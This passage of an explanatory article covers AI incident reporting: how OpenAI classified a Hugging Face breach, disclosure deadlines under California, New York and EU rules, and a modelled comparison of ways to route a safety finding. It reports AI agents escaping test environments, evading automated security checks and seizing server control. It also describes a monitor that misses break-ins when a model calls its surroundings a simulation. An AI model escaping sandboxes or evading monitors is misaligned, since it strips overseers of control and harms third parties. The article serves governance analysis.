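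How a company classifies an incident can also determine whether a deadline to act begins. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the Hugging Face breach as mainly a security problem, so it followed an established security procedure. It handled the separate wiki incident more like a research finding. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the breach. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

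Departments are most likely to leave a finding to each other when it concerns unfamiliar AI behavior. A company can address this by assigning every finding that doesn't fit a category to one person, whose deadline to act starts when she receives it.

An employee who thinks OpenAI should publish an incident can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule her. By November, disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, EconoTimes reported. This gives employees a clear place to take disputes, but the people who decide work for the company that disclosure might embarrass.

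Anthropic has fewer fixed dates for correcting faults. It promises to investigate reported breaches of its policy "promptly" but doesn't specify a number of days. It does set itself a 30-day deadline to publish an analysis if it determines that a model it uses only internally could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed.

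Each of Anthropic's risk reports must discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report, and any roadmap goals the company missed. Readers can therefore compare promises with results every three to six months, provided Anthropic has noticed the departures.

### What companies must report by law

Governments have begun to set deadlines of their own. The table covers the main ones for frontier AI developers.

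| Rule | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
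| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

The EU code gives companies two days to report a model's involvement in serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. When OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, The Next Web pointed out that the company had signed the code. Both have a point, because the code sets clear deadlines for reporting serious harm, but much misaligned behavior causes no such harm.

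California's definition is narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. It covers four things:

- someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in a way that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

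The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and involved no stolen weights, so only the fourth seems a plausible fit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that outside investigators found the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. But a lawyer could dispute whether this was deception or showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also exempts behavior that a test was designed to bring out. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not escape, so the exemption might not apply. A company could still reasonably argue that it had no duty to report an incident this alarming.

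State officials can act without a statutory report, though by then the damage has usually happened. California's attorney general announced a lawsuit in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena.

These laws differ on whether they cover models that a company uses only internally. California defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify. New York's law borrows much of California's framework and should work similarly. The EU's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and The Next Web noted that this never happened with the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so Article 55 might have covered some of the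 activity if Sol was already on the EU market.

This gap is serious because companies test their most capable models before release, often with some safeguards switched off. Responders discovered on July 5 that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package server. If a wider rule had counted that as a serious breach by a covered model, the code's five-day reporting deadline would have expired on July 10, one day before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A report filed that day would almost certainly have been too late for a regulator to prevent the break-in, but writing it might have made OpenAI's leaders ask about the message board before testing resumed.

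California requires companies to report an incident but does not require the Office of Emergency Services to reply or see that anyone corrects the fault. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, which may help others spot patterns. The EU's rules go further and, at least on paper, cover most of the steps from a record to a correction. Under Article 55, companies must report possible corrective measures as well as the facts. Companies that sign the code agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The AI Office can demand changes to a model or restrict its sale.

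Companies need internal procedures to meet these deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has a section on handling critical safety incidents, from detection and triage to external reporting.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. None of the pending bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying advanced models without taking part. This would be a default action of a kind, because a developer that skipped the tests could not lawfully release its model.

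### One finding, sent three ways

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a monitor fails to flag break-ins whenever the model describes its surroundings as a simulation. She can report this in three ways.

**She emails 200 colleagues.** Somebody will almost certainly open the message. If four people understand how serious the problem is and each is 20 percent likely to take it on, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent, as before. But the volunteer may work on something unrelated and have no authority over the monitor. The volunteer might give up after two unanswered messages, or might persuade the right team to change the monitor, but nobody is required to test the result.

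If a tester reports a finding privately to the head of monitoring, the head has the authority to act and knows that the problem is her responsibility. But the head may be busy, misread the finding or decide that it can wait until after a product launch. If she does nothing, only the tester will know.

The finding goes to the head of monitoring through a list that all 200 recipients can see. The list shows the finding, its owner and a 14-day deadline. The owner must reply in writing with a plan or a refusal. If the owner doesn't reply, the company stops every test that relies on the monitor. After any fix, another team reruns the original test to see whether the fix worked.

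The table assigns invented chances to the six steps, with each chance assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Step | Email to 200 | Private owner | Visible owner with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads it | 99% | 90% | 98% |
| They understand it | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Somebody takes responsibility | 59% | 85% | 95% |
| They have the power to act | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| They act | 70% | 70% | 90% |
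| Somebody checks that it worked | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| **Confirmed correction** | **6%** | **12%** | **64%** |

The third method was bound to do well because each extra duty raises the invented figures. But the ranking would hold even if the deadline and the follow-up added nothing. The last two steps would then stay at 70 and 30 percent, and the visible owner would still produce a confirmed correction about 17 percent of the time.

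The follow-up check accounts for much of the difference. If another team reliably checked the private owner's work too, her figure would rise from 12 to 35 percent. Somebody acts 20 percent of the time after the email, 39 percent with the private owner and 72 percent with the visible one. Some of the unchecked fixes would have worked, but the company can't tell which ones without a check.

The private method depends heavily on the owner's willingness to take responsibility. If fixing the monitor would delay her own launch, her chance of taking responsibility might drop from 85 to 20 percent. The chance of a confirmed correction would then be about 3 percent, half that of the mass email. The two methods are equally likely to produce a confirmed correction when her chance of taking responsibility is about 44 percent, so a tester who distrusts the owner has a sensible reason to email everybody.

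Visibility provides some protection against a reluctant owner. Her colleagues can reasonably leave the finding to her for 14 days, but if she hasn't answered by then, they can all see it. If that pressure and the threat of stopping the tests kept her chance of taking responsibility at 70 percent, the chance of a confirmed correction would be about 48 percent.

If the first owner misses the deadline, the company still shouldn't rely on the 200 recipients to step in, because each could again wait for someone else to act (the volunteer's dilemma). The tests should stop automatically, and the finding should go to a named backup who doesn't report to the first owner.

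Like Project Zero's announcements, the list could name the affected system, the owner and the date, and leave the technical details to the people doing the repair so that others can't use them to exploit the weakness. The team that reruns the test, not the owner, should decide when a finding is closed, much as the NTSB decides when a recommendation is closed.
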